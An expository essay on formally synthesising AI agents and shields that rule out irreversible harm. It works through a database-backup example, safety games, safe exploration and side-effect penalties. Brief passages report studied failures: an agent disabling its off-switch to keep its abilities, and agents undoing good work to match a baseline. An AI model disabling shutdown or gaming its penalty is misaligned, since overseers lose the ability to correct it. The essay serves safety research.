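# Correct-by-construction synthesis of AI agents and guarantees against irreversible harm

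## What it means for an agent to be correct by construction

An AI agent is correct by construction when its designers derive it, or at least the part that decides what it may do, from a formal specification. A specification defines acceptable behaviour in a language with exact rules. The derivation also produces a proof that the agent meets the specification, so designers don't have to establish this by trial. The idea began in circuit design in the 1950s, and engineers have since used it for device drivers, robots and manufacturing plants. It matters most where a mistake is permanent, because finding the error afterwards cannot undo the harm. The proof always relies on a mathematical model of the agent's surroundings, and if the model is wrong, the proof may not hold for the agent in practice.

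### The agent, its environment and a small example

An agent works in a loop. It observes the situation and picks an action, the environment responds, and the loop repeats from the resulting situation. The environment is everything the agent does not choose, such as users, other programs, and hardware.

For example, an agent might look after a database. The live copy either exists or doesn't, and so does a backup, so there are four possible states. In each step, the agent waits, writes a log line, makes a backup, deletes the backup, or restores the live copy from the backup. The disk may fail in any step. A failure destroys the live copy and any backup the agent began in that step, because an incomplete backup is useless.

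| Action | If the disk works | If the disk fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | No change | No live copy |
| Write a log line | No change to either copy | No live copy |
| Make a backup | Backup exists | No live copy, no new backup |
| Delete the backup | No backup | No live copy, no backup |
| Restore | Live copy exists | No live copy; backup stays |

An action with nothing to work on, such as restoring without a backup, has no effect. A new backup replaces an older one only once it is complete, so the older one survives a failure. A spare disk is ready by the next step. Harm means that neither copy exists, which is true in only one state, the unsafe state.

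The table and these details make up a world model, a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the agent's actions. A state-action pair is a state together with one action the agent could take there. The database has twenty (four states times five actions). Real agents have vastly more, but the same questions apply to them, and later sections use this example to work through those questions.

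A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state, such as "always wait". *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) defines a policy more generally as a map from the whole history so far to a probability distribution over the available actions. A policy is deterministic if it always puts all the probability on one action, and memoryless if its choice depends only on the current state. "Make a backup every tenth step" is deterministic but needs memory, because the agent has to count steps.

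The database requirement can be written in linear temporal logic, the usual language for such specifications, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic: G for "at every step from now on", F for "at some step, now or later", X for "at the next step", and a U b for "a holds until b does, and b does eventually hold". The requirement is G(live ∨ backup), meaning that at every step at least one copy exists. The same operators can express conditions that depend on what has already happened. Goodall and colleagues use the example of a robot that must collect three items, press a button once, and then keep out of a dangerous zone forever. The last part is roughly G(pressed → X G ¬zone). The robot's policy needs some record of how many items it already has. The standard method is to build an automaton (a machine with finitely many states) from the formula and run it alongside the world model, so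 that the combined state includes this record.

### Testing, verification and synthesis

Testing runs an existing agent in a finite set of situations and shows how it behaved in them. If the disk works in all ten thousand test runs of the database agent, the tests don't show what the agent does to the data when the disk fails. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) point out that systematically generated tests still raise confidence in a system, even though they prove nothing, and that for machine-learned components the failing cases can be added to the training data.

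Verification also starts from an existing agent, but it needs two further inputs. Seshia and colleagues describe a verifier that takes a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property, and outputs "yes" if the system satisfies the property in that environment and "no" if it does not. A "yes" covers every run the environment model allows, whereas a test covers only one. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails. Some tools attach a certificate to a "yes", a mathematical object that lets someone else check the proof without having to find it again.

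Synthesis takes only the world model and the specification as input and produces the agent. If no policy can satisfy the specification in that world model, the specification is unrealizable, and a complete synthesis procedure reports this. Spot's command-line tool *ltlfsynt* takes a temporal-logic formula over input and output signals and can either decide whether a controller exists or build one as a circuit of logic gates.

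That second possible answer is useful because it shows that the specification is at fault. An engineer who has only a verifier, and who has unknowingly written an unrealizable specification, will get a "no" for every design they try, with no sign that the specification is the problem. According to Finkbeiner's lecture notes, *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, one practical reason interest in synthesis revived in the 1980s was the wish to catch such specifications before verification.

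Synthesis removes the work of writing the agent, but somebody still has to write the world model and the specification. This is manageable for a cache protocol or a device driver, because the interface between system and environment is well defined. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list all the variables that matter. The usual remedy is an over-approximate model, which includes more behaviours than the real environment has. With such a model, a verifier produces false alarms, while a synthesis procedure may return an overcautious agent or none at all, because it has to guard against events that cannot happen.

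### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Any violation shows up after finitely many steps. For example, if the database agent violates G(live ∨ backup), both copies are gone at some particular step. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite stretch of behaviour can violate it, because the good thing may still happen later.

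Finkbeiner illustrates safety and liveness properties with an arbiter, a circuit that shares one communication bus between two clients. The arbiter must never grant the bus to both clients at once, which is a safety property. It must also grant every request, immediately or later, which is a liveness property for each client. An arbiter that never grants the bus satisfies the safety property, and only the liveness properties rule it out.

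A specification can allow behavior the designer did not intend. Finkbeiner describes a five-state machine that keeps track of requests and answers each of them, and a much simpler one that ignores the inputs and grants the bus to each client in turn. Both are correct, because the specification does not forbid grants that nobody requested. A synthesis procedure may return either, so a designer who wants grants only on request must include that in the specification.

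The same gap exists for AI agents, since an agent that refuses every task will often satisfy a list of prohibitions. The database specification has no liveness part, so an agent that does nothing useful satisfies it as long as the data survive. Preventing permanent harm depends mostly on the safety part anyway, since "this loss never occurs" is a safety property. Safety properties are also easier to handle. Goodall and colleagues note that the safety fragment of temporal logic admits deterministic monitors, which are simple programs that can follow the run step by step and flag a violation when it occurs.

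### A worst-case environment or a probabilistic one

The database model allows the disk to fail but does not specify how often. There are two standard ways to treat events that the agent does not control, and they lead to different guarantees.

One approach is to treat the environment as an opponent in a game. At each step the environment may respond in any way the world model allows, and a policy is correct only if it satisfies the specification against every possible sequence of responses. If a disk can fail in a step, the policy has to cope with a failure in that step, however rare such failures are.

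The other is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, an initial state, the actions available in each state, and a known probability distribution over next states for each state-action pair. The distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In an MDP, a policy satisfies a specification with some probability, and the designer can look for the policy with the highest probability or accept any policy whose probability is above a threshold.

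The two readings give very different results in a toy model from Goodall and colleagues. The requirement is that whenever a holds, b holds at the next step. The only action in the first state leads to a satisfactory state with probability 0.7 and to a violation with probability 0.3, so the best policy satisfies the requirement with probability 0.7. If the same model is read as a game, the specification is unrealizable because the opponent takes the bad branch every time.

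Which reading is better depends on what the designer knows. The game needs no failure statistics, but it can rule out agents that would work well in practice. The MDP needs probabilities that someone has to measure or estimate, and when the estimates come from data, the guarantee either holds only with high confidence or only fits the observations so far. Small risks per step also accumulate over long runs. If the steps are independent, an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance per step has about a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a thousand steps.

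In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers in this field most often express safety by attaching a cost to bad events and requiring the expected total cost to stay below a limit, usually with later costs discounted. Goodall and colleagues object that a policy can meet such a limit by pushing its violations far into the future, where discounting makes them count for less, and that a limit on an average does not constrain any single run. This seems decisive for the database, because its owner wants to keep the data in the run that actually happens.

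### From Church's circuits to controllers

Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1957, for circuits. Given a requirement in a suitable logic, he wanted a procedure that would produce a circuit satisfying it, or else "determine that there is no such circuit". Thomas (2008), in *Church's Problem and a Tour through Automata Theory*, explains the problem with a machine that reads an endless stream of bits and must answer each bit at once with a bit of its own, under these conditions:

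- whenever the input is 1, the output is 1;
- the output never contains two 0s in a row;
- if the input contains infinitely many 0s, so does the output.

Always answering 1 satisfies the first two conditions but fails the third. A machine can satisfy all three conditions by answering every 1 with 1 and every 0 with the opposite of its last output, which requires a single bit of memory.

The machine in this example faces the same restrictions as an agent. Its output at any moment may depend only on the input so far. It therefore cannot output every second input bit, because it would soon need bits that have not arrived. Its memory must also be finite, so it cannot output each input bit twice, because it would keep falling further behind the input and have to store an ever longer backlog. The database agent is in a similar position when it has to choose its action before it knows whether the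 disk will fail in that step.

Büchi and Landweber (1969), in *Solving sequential conditions by finite-state strategies*, solved Church's problem by turning it into a game. As Finkbeiner describes it, the method translates the formula into an automaton, makes the automaton deterministic, and lays out a finite graph on which the system and the environment take turns to move. Play goes on forever, but because the graph is finite, an algorithm can determine who wins, and the winner needs only finite memory. A winning strategy for the system is the program to be synthesized. Church had not restricted the problem to finite-state systems. *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) traces that restriction to Büchi and Landweber, whom most of the field followed.

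The existing procedure was hopelessly slow. For the logic that Büchi and Landweber used, no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time needed to translate a formula into an automaton, and Larry Stockmeyer wrote in his 1974 thesis that any search for an efficient algorithm was "foredoomed". Translating the temporal logic that Amir Pnueli introduced into computer science into deterministic automata takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, which is still very slow but far better than before.

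*On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) addresses the synthesis, from temporal logic, of programs that keep interacting with their environment instead of computing one answer and stopping. A later talk, *Synthesis of Designs* (Pnueli, 2006), presents this as controller synthesis applied to programs. In controller synthesis, the controller can choose some of a plant's actions but not others. Similarly, a reactive module can choose its own actions but not the environment's. The task, which is nearly the same as the database agent's, is to find a strategy for the controllable actions that maintains the specification whatever the environment does, and then to derive a program from that strategy.

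Pnueli and Rosner also showed that the synthesis problem can be undecidable when the system consists of several processes that each receive their own inputs, even with only two independent processes. This means that no algorithm solves the problem in every case. The same limit applies to synthesising a team of agents that each have a partial view.

Practical tools appeared in the 2000s, mostly because researchers restricted the logic and searched only for small implementations. Finkbeiner lists among the first real designs an arbiter for the AMBA AHB bus, an industry standard for on-chip communication, and a driver for an Intel ethernet controller. A 2014 competition compared tools on roughly 500 benchmark problems. Finkbeiner still thought the algorithms' performance needed much improvement. In parallel work on controllers, *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (Filippidis,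 Murray and Holzmann, 2016) proposed a language in which an engineer can state a synthesis problem partly as an ordinary program and partly as logic. The language treats the problem as a two-player game with full information, so the controller always knows the state. The database example makes the same assumption.

### What a designer can synthesise

The classical approach synthesises the whole policy, so every choice the agent makes follows from the derivation, and the world model has to cover everything relevant to the task. This is realistic for an arbiter but not for an agent that answers email or writes software, because nobody has a formal model of what a good reply is.

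A designer can instead leave the policy to machine learning and synthesise only a filter around it, called a shield. The learned policy proposes an action, and the shield either passes it to the environment or replaces it with a permitted one. The world model then only has to cover what is relevant to the harm. Even if the database agent were a large neural network that no one understands, the shield would still only have to check twenty state-action pairs.

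A synthesised program can also contain learned parts, for instance an image classifier whose output feeds into ordinary code. These parts are hard to specify, since nobody can say in logic what a pedestrian looks like. Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead, for example that a moving car keeps a minimum distance from every object. Such a requirement does not mention the classifier. To obtain learned components that satisfy a formal requirement, they suggest pairing the learner with a tool that searches for violations. The learner proposes a component, the tool returns a case in which the component fails, and the learner tries again with that case added.

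Seshia and colleagues expected full synthesis to be difficult or impossible for many AI systems, including autonomous cars, and recommended combining proofs at design time with checks and recovery at run time. One such arrangement, Simplex, pairs a complex, error-prone module with a simple, verified backup. The system has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent the harm, so the designer has to know which actions would make it too late to switch.

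## Which irreversible outcomes must be ruled out

An action is irreversible, in the technical sense, if it leaves the agent unable to return to an earlier state. After such an action, it is too late to switch to a backup. But many irreversible actions are harmless, and much harm is reversible, so a designer who wants to prohibit some actions absolutely has to decide which combinations of irreversibility and harm justify it.

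### Irreversibility and ergodicity

Whether an agent can get from one state of an MDP to another depends on its policy and on chance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes slow routes count for less. With γ = 1, the reachability is the highest probability with which any policy ever gets to y. An action that leads from s to s′ is then reversible if R(s′; s) = 1 and irreversible if the value is lower. A value of 0 means that there is no way back at all.

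Whether an action is irreversible depends on what the state includes. In the four-state model of the database, writing a log line doesn't change the state, so there is nothing to reverse. If the state also includes the length of a log that only grows, writing a line is irreversible. If it included the date and time, every action would be irreversible.

Whether losing the live copy is irreversible also depends on how the designer models disk failures. The agent can try to restore the live copy from the backup. If the disk fails with some fixed probability below one, repeated attempts eventually succeed with probability one. If the designer instead assumes an opponent who can break the disk at every step, the opponent can prevent the restoration forever. The backup survives in both cases, so the agent can guarantee that at least one copy exists even when it can't guarantee that the service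 always comes back.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) bases its account of safety on ergodicity. An MDP is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy, so it can eventually recover from any mistake. Most algorithms that learn by exploring assume ergodicity, but most physical systems aren't ergodic. For example, a robot helicopter that has crashed cannot take off again. In the paper's simplest test world, a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5, the agent can step down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, so it cannot get out of a deep pit.

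Since real environments are rarely ergodic, Moldovan and Abbeel restrict the agent to policies that keep a way home open with at least a chosen probability δ. An exploring policy πₒ is δ-safe, for a home state s₀ and a recall time T, if there is a return policy πᵣ such that

P(the agent reaches s₀ | it follows πₒ until T and πᵣ afterwards) ≥ δ

The probability is an average over all the worlds the designer considers possible, and the agent must use the same return policy in all of them. Suppose the way home leads through the left corridor in one possible world and through the right corridor in another, and the agent cannot tell which world it is in. A way home exists in both, but the agent may not find it, and the definition correctly counts this as a risk. Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method works in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel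 therefore impose a stricter condition that is easier to compute but excludes some safe policies.

They also object to sorting states or state-action pairs into safe and unsafe ones, as a list of prohibitions does. In their counterexample, two policies share a state-action pair. One is safe at level 0.8, while the other repeats a risky action and is certain to end in a trap. The same problem arises with the database. Suppose the disk fails in one step out of a thousand, and the agent deletes the backup and then makes a new one. A failure in either step destroys everything, so the data survive each cycle with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. At δ = 0.99, the agent may do this five times but not six. A list of forbidden pairs cannot express this limit unless the state includes a counter.

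The objection does not hold when the tolerated risk is zero. Even the first deletion is then unacceptable, so it is enough to block the agent from deleting an existing backup. This makes absolute prohibitions easier to enforce than small risk budgets, whatever their moral weight.

### Irreversible is not the same as harmful

The database shows that one of the two properties can hold without the other. In the table, harm means any loss to the owner, which is broader than the harm named in the specification.

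| Event | Way back? | Harm to the owner? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent appends a log line | No | No |
| The live copy disappears while a backup exists | Yes, by restoring | Yes, the service is down for a while |
| Both copies disappear | No | Yes |

Researchers have combined the two properties in different ways. In an earlier workshop version of their paper, Moldovan and Abbeel list the ability to return as one of several possible meanings of safety. For a chemical plant, safety might instead mean keeping expected revenue above a floor during experiments. For a helicopter, an expert pilot might specify the ranges of speed and tilt from which it can land safely after a shutdown.

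Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, require both at once. Each state has a safety value r(s) that must be at least a threshold h, and the agent must also be able to get back. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) restates their rule as an intersection:

R(S) = R^safe(S) ∩ R^ergodic(R^safe(S), S)

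Here S is the set of states the agent already trusts. The first set on the right contains the states that pass the harm threshold, judged from what the agent knows about S. The second contains the states the agent can reach and leave again by a path through acceptable states. A state must be in both sets, so the rule excludes everything that is harmful *or* irreversible. This is sensible for a robot on unknown ground, but it would stop the database agent from writing logs and would treat a brief outage like the loss of all the data.

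Prohibiting only outcomes that are both harmful and irreversible allows the agent far more actions than prohibiting all irreversible outcomes. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point with an agent asked to cook an omelette. If the agent must always be able to return to its starting state, it can never break an egg, so it cannot do the task.

### Fatal actions, supercritical states and dead ends

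The action that causes a permanent loss may come well before the loss itself. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem with gas turbines, and they classify states and actions by what can still happen after them:

- A transition is *fatal* if its reward r is below a safety threshold τ. An action is fatal in a state if it has a positive probability of causing a fatal transition there.
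- A state is *supercritical* if no policy starting from it can guarantee that a fatal transition never occurs. An action is supercritical if it leads to such a state with positive probability.
- A state is *critical* if it is not supercritical but offers at least one fatal or supercritical action.
- A state is *safe* if it is neither critical nor supercritical.

In their simulated turbine, the controller can change the fuel level f by 0.05 per step, and humming h in the combustion chamber can damage the machine. After each step, the fuel level is f′ and the humming is h′ = max(2f′h, f′/5). The reward is 4f′² − ((h′ − f′/5)/5)², and τ = −1.

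A transition into a state where the turbine has fuel 0.95 and humming 1 has a reward of about 3.6, close to the model's maximum. Even if the controller then cuts the fuel at every step, the humming rises to 1.8, 3.1, 4.9, 7.3 and 10.3, and the fifth transition has a reward of about −2.2, which is fatal. More fuel would make the humming grow faster. The state is already supercritical despite its high reward, so a controller that monitored only the current reward would get no warning.

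In the database, a transition is fatal if it ends with no copy. When there is a live copy but no backup, every action is fatal because the disk may fail during that step. This state is supercritical, although nothing has gone wrong yet. It is also dangerous, meaning the environment can force an unsafe state from it whatever the agent does. The safe set contains the states from which the agent can always avoid harm, here the two states with a backup. Deleting the backup in either state is a forbidden pair because it may take the agent out of the safe set. Larger models need an algorithm that finds such pairs by working backwards from the harm.

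Hans and colleagues define "safe" more narrowly. Under their definition, both states in the safe set are critical because the agent can always delete an existing backup, and no state of the database is safe. They require exploration to start in a safe state, so they would not call the database safely explorable, even though an agent that never deletes a backup never loses the data.

*Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) defines a more hopeless kind of state, the dead end, from which every trajectory reaches an undesired terminal state with probability 1 after finitely many steps. The agent receives a signal when it enters the terminal state but not when it enters the dead end, which may come much earlier. If the database agent could start a job that wipes both copies three steps later, and nobody could cancel the job, the states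 in between would be dead ends even though both copies still existed. A state with a live copy but no backup is not a dead end, because the agent can make a new backup, which works in 999 cases out of a thousand.

The 2019 paper also contains a security condition, which limits how often a policy may choose an action that leads to dead ends. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, generalise it for intensive care, where a dead end is a condition from which the patient will die whatever the doctors do. Let P_D(s, a) be the probability that treatment a leads from s to a dead end, and F_D(s, a) the probability that it leads to immediate death. Then, for every λ between 0 and 1:

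P_D(s, a) + F_D(s, a) ≥ λ ⟹ π(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ

A treatment that leads to a dead end or to death with probability 0.8 may have a probability of at most 0.2 under the policy. Nobody knows these probabilities directly, so the medical paper obtains them from a value function. The agent receives a reward of −1 on reaching a bad terminal state and 0 otherwise, without discounting. If Q*_D(s, a) is the best expected total after choosing a in s, then −Q*_D(s, a) is the lowest possible probability of a bad outcome, given the best treatment from then on. The value is −1 for every action exactly when s is a dead end. A policy meets the security condition for all λ if it satisfies

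π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q*_D(s, a)

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate such values from sepsis patients' records. By these estimates, 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. Because the estimates come from past records and imperfect networks, they can identify treatments to re-examine but cannot prove that any particular one was a mistake.

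The condition is a very weak prohibition when disasters are rare. With both copies present, deleting the backup leads to a total loss with probability at least 1 − 0.999², or about 0.002, so the formula lets the agent choose deletion with probability up to 0.998. An agent that deleted the backup this often, and made a new one each time, would lose the data after about a thousand steps on average. The condition bans an action outright only when harm is certain, such as deleting the backup when the live copy is already gone. This is reasonable for a doctor, whose options may all be risky, but the database agent can simply leave the backup alone.

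*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) proves that blocking only the entrances to dead ends leaves an agent more room to explore than an earlier method did, without making it less safe. But the proof assumes that every state is a failure, a dead end or a state from which the right actions avoid dead ends forever. Having a live copy but no backup fits none of these categories, because chance could destroy the copy whatever the agent does. Where chance can destroy something, the designer has to keep the agent out of dangerous states as well as dead ends.

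### The case for prohibiting only irreversible harm

Designers can learn from an agent's mistakes when they are able to try again. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes specifying an agent's goals as a repeated game. In each round, the designers supply a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct the function after seeing what goes wrong. If a factory robot drives to the wrong place, they lose only one round, but correcting the reward function does not restore expensive equipment the robot has broken. Prohibiting recoverable mistakes as strictly as permanent ones would remove much of the evidence designers use to find their own errors.

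A ban on irreversible moves may help an agent learn. In randomly generated grid worlds, Moldovan and Abbeel's constraint increased the share of the map the agent explored, because the unconstrained agent kept getting stuck.

A specification that rules out only irreversible outcomes can also be short. "At every step, at least one copy exists" fits on one line, and its world model has four states, while a specification of everything a good database administrator does would never be finished. Adding requirements makes it more likely that two of them conflict and the specification becomes unrealizable. People also have to read the specification and agree that it matches what they meant, because no proof can check that.

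Economists reached a related conclusion in 1974. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, studying the development of natural areas, and Claude Henry, studying investment, independently showed that making an irreversible choice before better information arrives gives up the value of acting on that information. Suppose that deleting an old archive today saves 10, but there is a one in ten chance that somebody needs it, in which case the loss is 80. Deleting it today is worth 10 − 8 = 2 on average. If the owner will know tomorrow whether anybody needs the archive, and deleting it then still saves 9, waiting is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The difference of 6.1 is the option value, the benefit of keeping the choice open for a day, and it exists even for an owner who does not mind risk. It disappears if no information will arrive, because deleting tomorrow would then be worth only 9 − 8 = 1.

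Option value justifies penalizing irreversible actions, but not banning them. If the savings were 100 today or 90 tomorrow, the owner should delete the archive at once, because deleting now would be worth 92 and waiting would be worth 81. An absolute ban needs a further premise, such as that no plausible saving could outweigh the loss, or that nobody can estimate the numbers well enough to trust the calculation. I find the second more convincing for AI agents, since the people who estimate the losses also wrote the reward function, which may be wrong.

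### Harms that such a rule can miss

Small harms can add up even when no single step looks irreversible. Suppose a fault corrupts one record a day in the live copy, and the agent overwrites the backup with the live copy every night. At least one copy exists at every step, so the specification holds, yet after a year 365 original records are gone. The designer can add to the state a count of the records that survive in neither copy, and require that it never exceed a limit. This is again a safety property, and it forbids the nightly replacement that would push the count past the limit. But the limit is a matter of judgement, and the count adds states. With a limit of 100, four states become about four hundred. The method also covers only the harms that somebody thought to count.

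Recovery may also be possible but too slow. If a hospital takes a week to restore its records, a patient may die in the meantime. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their framework can require a return within a fixed number of steps. For the database, the designer could require that the live copy be restored within k steps of any loss. This requirement is also a safety property. No agent can guarantee it against an opponent who breaks the disk every time. If the disk fails with probability p per step, an agent that keeps trying to restore the copy succeeds in time with probability 1 − p^k.

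Expensive repairs raise a similar problem. The discount factor in Krakovna and colleagues' reachability measure accounts for the time a return takes but not its cost, as they point out, so a ruinously expensive one-step repair scores the same as a free one. A designer can deal with this by leaving unaffordable repairs out of the world model, so that the agent's derivation treats the damage as permanent.

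Inaction can be as destructive as action. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash at almost any moment. A rule that always permits waiting would fail here. Prohibitions on state-action pairs can also cover waiting, because waiting is one of the actions. If a storage provider deleted the backup unless the agent renewed it every thirty steps, waiting in the thirtieth step would be forbidden, just like deleting the backup. This works only if the world model includes the provider's rule. Hans and colleagues likewise use a backup policy as their fallback, a controller that steers the turbine back to a known safe region instead of stopping it.

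### Penalties in place of prohibitions

All of these prohibitions require somebody to say what counts as harm. Researchers who doubt that designers can list every harm in advance have proposed putting a price on lost possibilities instead. In Krakovna and colleagues' version, the agent's reward at each step becomes

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

where s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the price. A large reward for the omelette can then outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, while a slightly shorter route does not justify walking into a vase.

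The simplest measure of deviation is 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum with the first irreversible action, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. In one test, an agent had to push a box out of its way, either sideways or into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. Both moves carried the full penalty, so the agent took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner.

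Relative reachability corrects this by averaging the loss over all states:

d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

The agent pushed the box sideways, which was the longer and better route, because pushing it into the corner makes more states unreachable and so incurs a larger penalty.

Relative reachability still measures lost possibilities rather than harm. If the database has a log with room for nine lines, there are forty states. When each action is compared with waiting, without discounting, writing the first log line makes the four states with an empty log unreachable, for a penalty of about 0.1. The penalty for deleting the only backup is about 0.0015 if the disk fails once in a thousand steps, because the agent can nearly always make another. A version of the measure that also accounts for what happens later if the agent keeps waiting penalizes the deletion more,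 but the penalty for the harmless log line is still 0.1. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value. That would help, but designers would again have to do part of the work of specifying what matters.

Attainable utility preservation, the method in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. For each of them, Q_{Rᵢ}(s, a) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect after action a in state s, with later rewards discounted, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The penalty and the adjusted reward are

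PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Q_{Rᵢ}(s, a) − Q_{Rᵢ}(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Q_{Rᵢ}(s, ∅), and λ sets the price. Turner and colleagues argue that abilities overlap. Broken equipment gets in the way of many goals, and one of these is probably the goal that the designers should have specified. In their small grid worlds, randomly generated auxiliary functions worked, and five of them were enough. This is good evidence that goals overlap in a small grid world, where nearly every goal involves moving around the same few squares. It says much less about a company's computer systems.

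The formula penalises increases in ability as well as decreases. An agent that disables its off-switch can do more than one about to be switched off, so penalising only decreases would not discourage disabling the switch. In Turner and colleagues' shutdown test, the variants that penalised only decreases failed for this reason. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising increases also discourages improvements that people want.

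Both methods depend heavily on the choice of baseline:

| Baseline | The world the agent compares with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent prevents changes that other people cause or want |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its last action | Delayed effects, and harm that inaction would also cause, can escape the penalty |

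Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in a simulated sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt. Agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility with the starting state as baseline took the dish off the belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because eating is irreversible. In another test, agents with the inaction baseline rescued a vase from a belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back to break, as it would have done without them. The stepwise baseline removed both behaviours.

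Turner and colleagues found that attainable utility preservation, with a stepwise baseline and a model for looking ahead, got the best outcome in all five of their test worlds. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed two of them. They expect that relative reachability would pass with their baseline and two-sided penalty, so the test does not show that measuring side effects by attainable goals works better than measuring them by reachable states. The stepwise baseline also doesn't help when an agent is driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would wreck the car, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in it.

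Unlike a prohibition, a penalty can discourage harms that nobody listed, but it cannot rule any harm out, because a large enough reward always outweighs it. Raising λ does not solve this. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal, and one with a very small λ caused side effects again. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) addresses this by adjusting the penalty while the agent runs, so that the long-run rate of bad outcomes stays below a chosen target. This guarantee suits errors that people can repair, but like other limits on an average, it is too weak to protect the database.

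## Computing the forbidden state-action pairs in a finite model

In a model too large to inspect by hand, a program has to find the dangerous states and the forbidden pairs. The standard method works backwards from the harm through the game between the agent and its environment.

### Solving the safety game

The environment wins if the game ever reaches an unsafe state, and the agent wins if that never happens. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article on filters for learning agents, gives the usual algorithm for working out who wins from which state:

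1. Start with a set D that contains only the unsafe states.
2. Find every state outside D in which the environment can answer each of the agent's actions with a move into D. Add these states to D.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

In symbols, D₀ is the set of unsafe states, and

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ {s : for every action a, some response to a leads from s into Dᵢ}

The states that step 2 adds are the dangerous ones, and the states outside D form the safe set. The forbidden pairs are those that can lead from the safe set into D.

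The article's example is a delivery drone that flies over a grid of cells in a southwest wind. In one cell next to a building, the drone can fly north or east, and either way the wind can push it into the building, so the cell is dangerous. The next two rounds add cells from which the wind can force a crash in two or three steps.

For the database, D starts with the single state in which neither copy exists. The first round adds the state with a live copy and no backup, because a disk failure there defeats every action. The two states with a backup stay outside D because the agent can wait and the backup survives. The second round adds nothing, so the algorithm stops. This table shows where each action can lead from the two safe states:

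| Action | From both copies | From the backup only |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Both copies, or backup only | Backup only |
| Write a log line | Both copies, or backup only | Backup only |
| Make a backup | Both copies, or backup only | Backup only |
| Delete the backup | Live copy only, or neither: **forbidden** | Neither: **forbidden** |
| Restore | Both copies, or backup only | Both copies, or backup only |

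Deleting the backup while a live copy exists is forbidden, even though the deletion destroys no live data. In this model, a check that covers only one step ahead would also forbid it, because the disk can fail during the deletion and destroy the live copy. But if a disk failure also interrupted the deletion, the backup would survive. The one-step check would then allow the deletion, because it could never lead directly to a total loss. The backward search would still forbid it, because a successful deletion leads to a dangerous state.

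The search can reach back much further than this. In the earlier example, an unstoppable job wipes both copies after three steps. Even if a backup exists, the first round adds the state with one step to go, and the next two rounds add the states with two and three steps to go. The state-action pair that starts the job is then forbidden.

### Why the result is exact

When the algorithm stops, every state in the safe set has at least one action after which all possible next states are also in the safe set. If a state had no such action, step 2 would have added it to D. The agent can therefore avoid harm forever by taking such an action in every state it reaches. A set with this property is called inductive, and we can prove this guarantee for infinitely long runs by checking only single steps.

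The database owner required only that at least one copy exist, but an agent can guarantee this, whatever the disk does, only by always keeping a backup. This stronger condition also serves as a certificate. Anyone can check it without rerunning the algorithm by confirming that the initial state satisfies it, that no unsafe state does, and that every allowed action preserves it whether or not the disk fails.

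The algorithm excludes only states from which the environment can force harm. If a state enters D in round i, the environment can do so within i steps. If the initial state ends up in D, the specification is unrealizable in that world model.

The program can avoid scanning all the states again in every round by keeping a count, for each state, of the actions it has not yet crossed off. When a state enters D, the program looks up the state-action pairs that can lead there and crosses them off. When a state has no actions left, it enters D too. The program handles each transition only once, so the running time is linear in the size of the graph. The database has forty transitions, two for each of its twenty pairs. Both safe states end with four actions left, and the two deletions crossed off there are the forbidden pairs.

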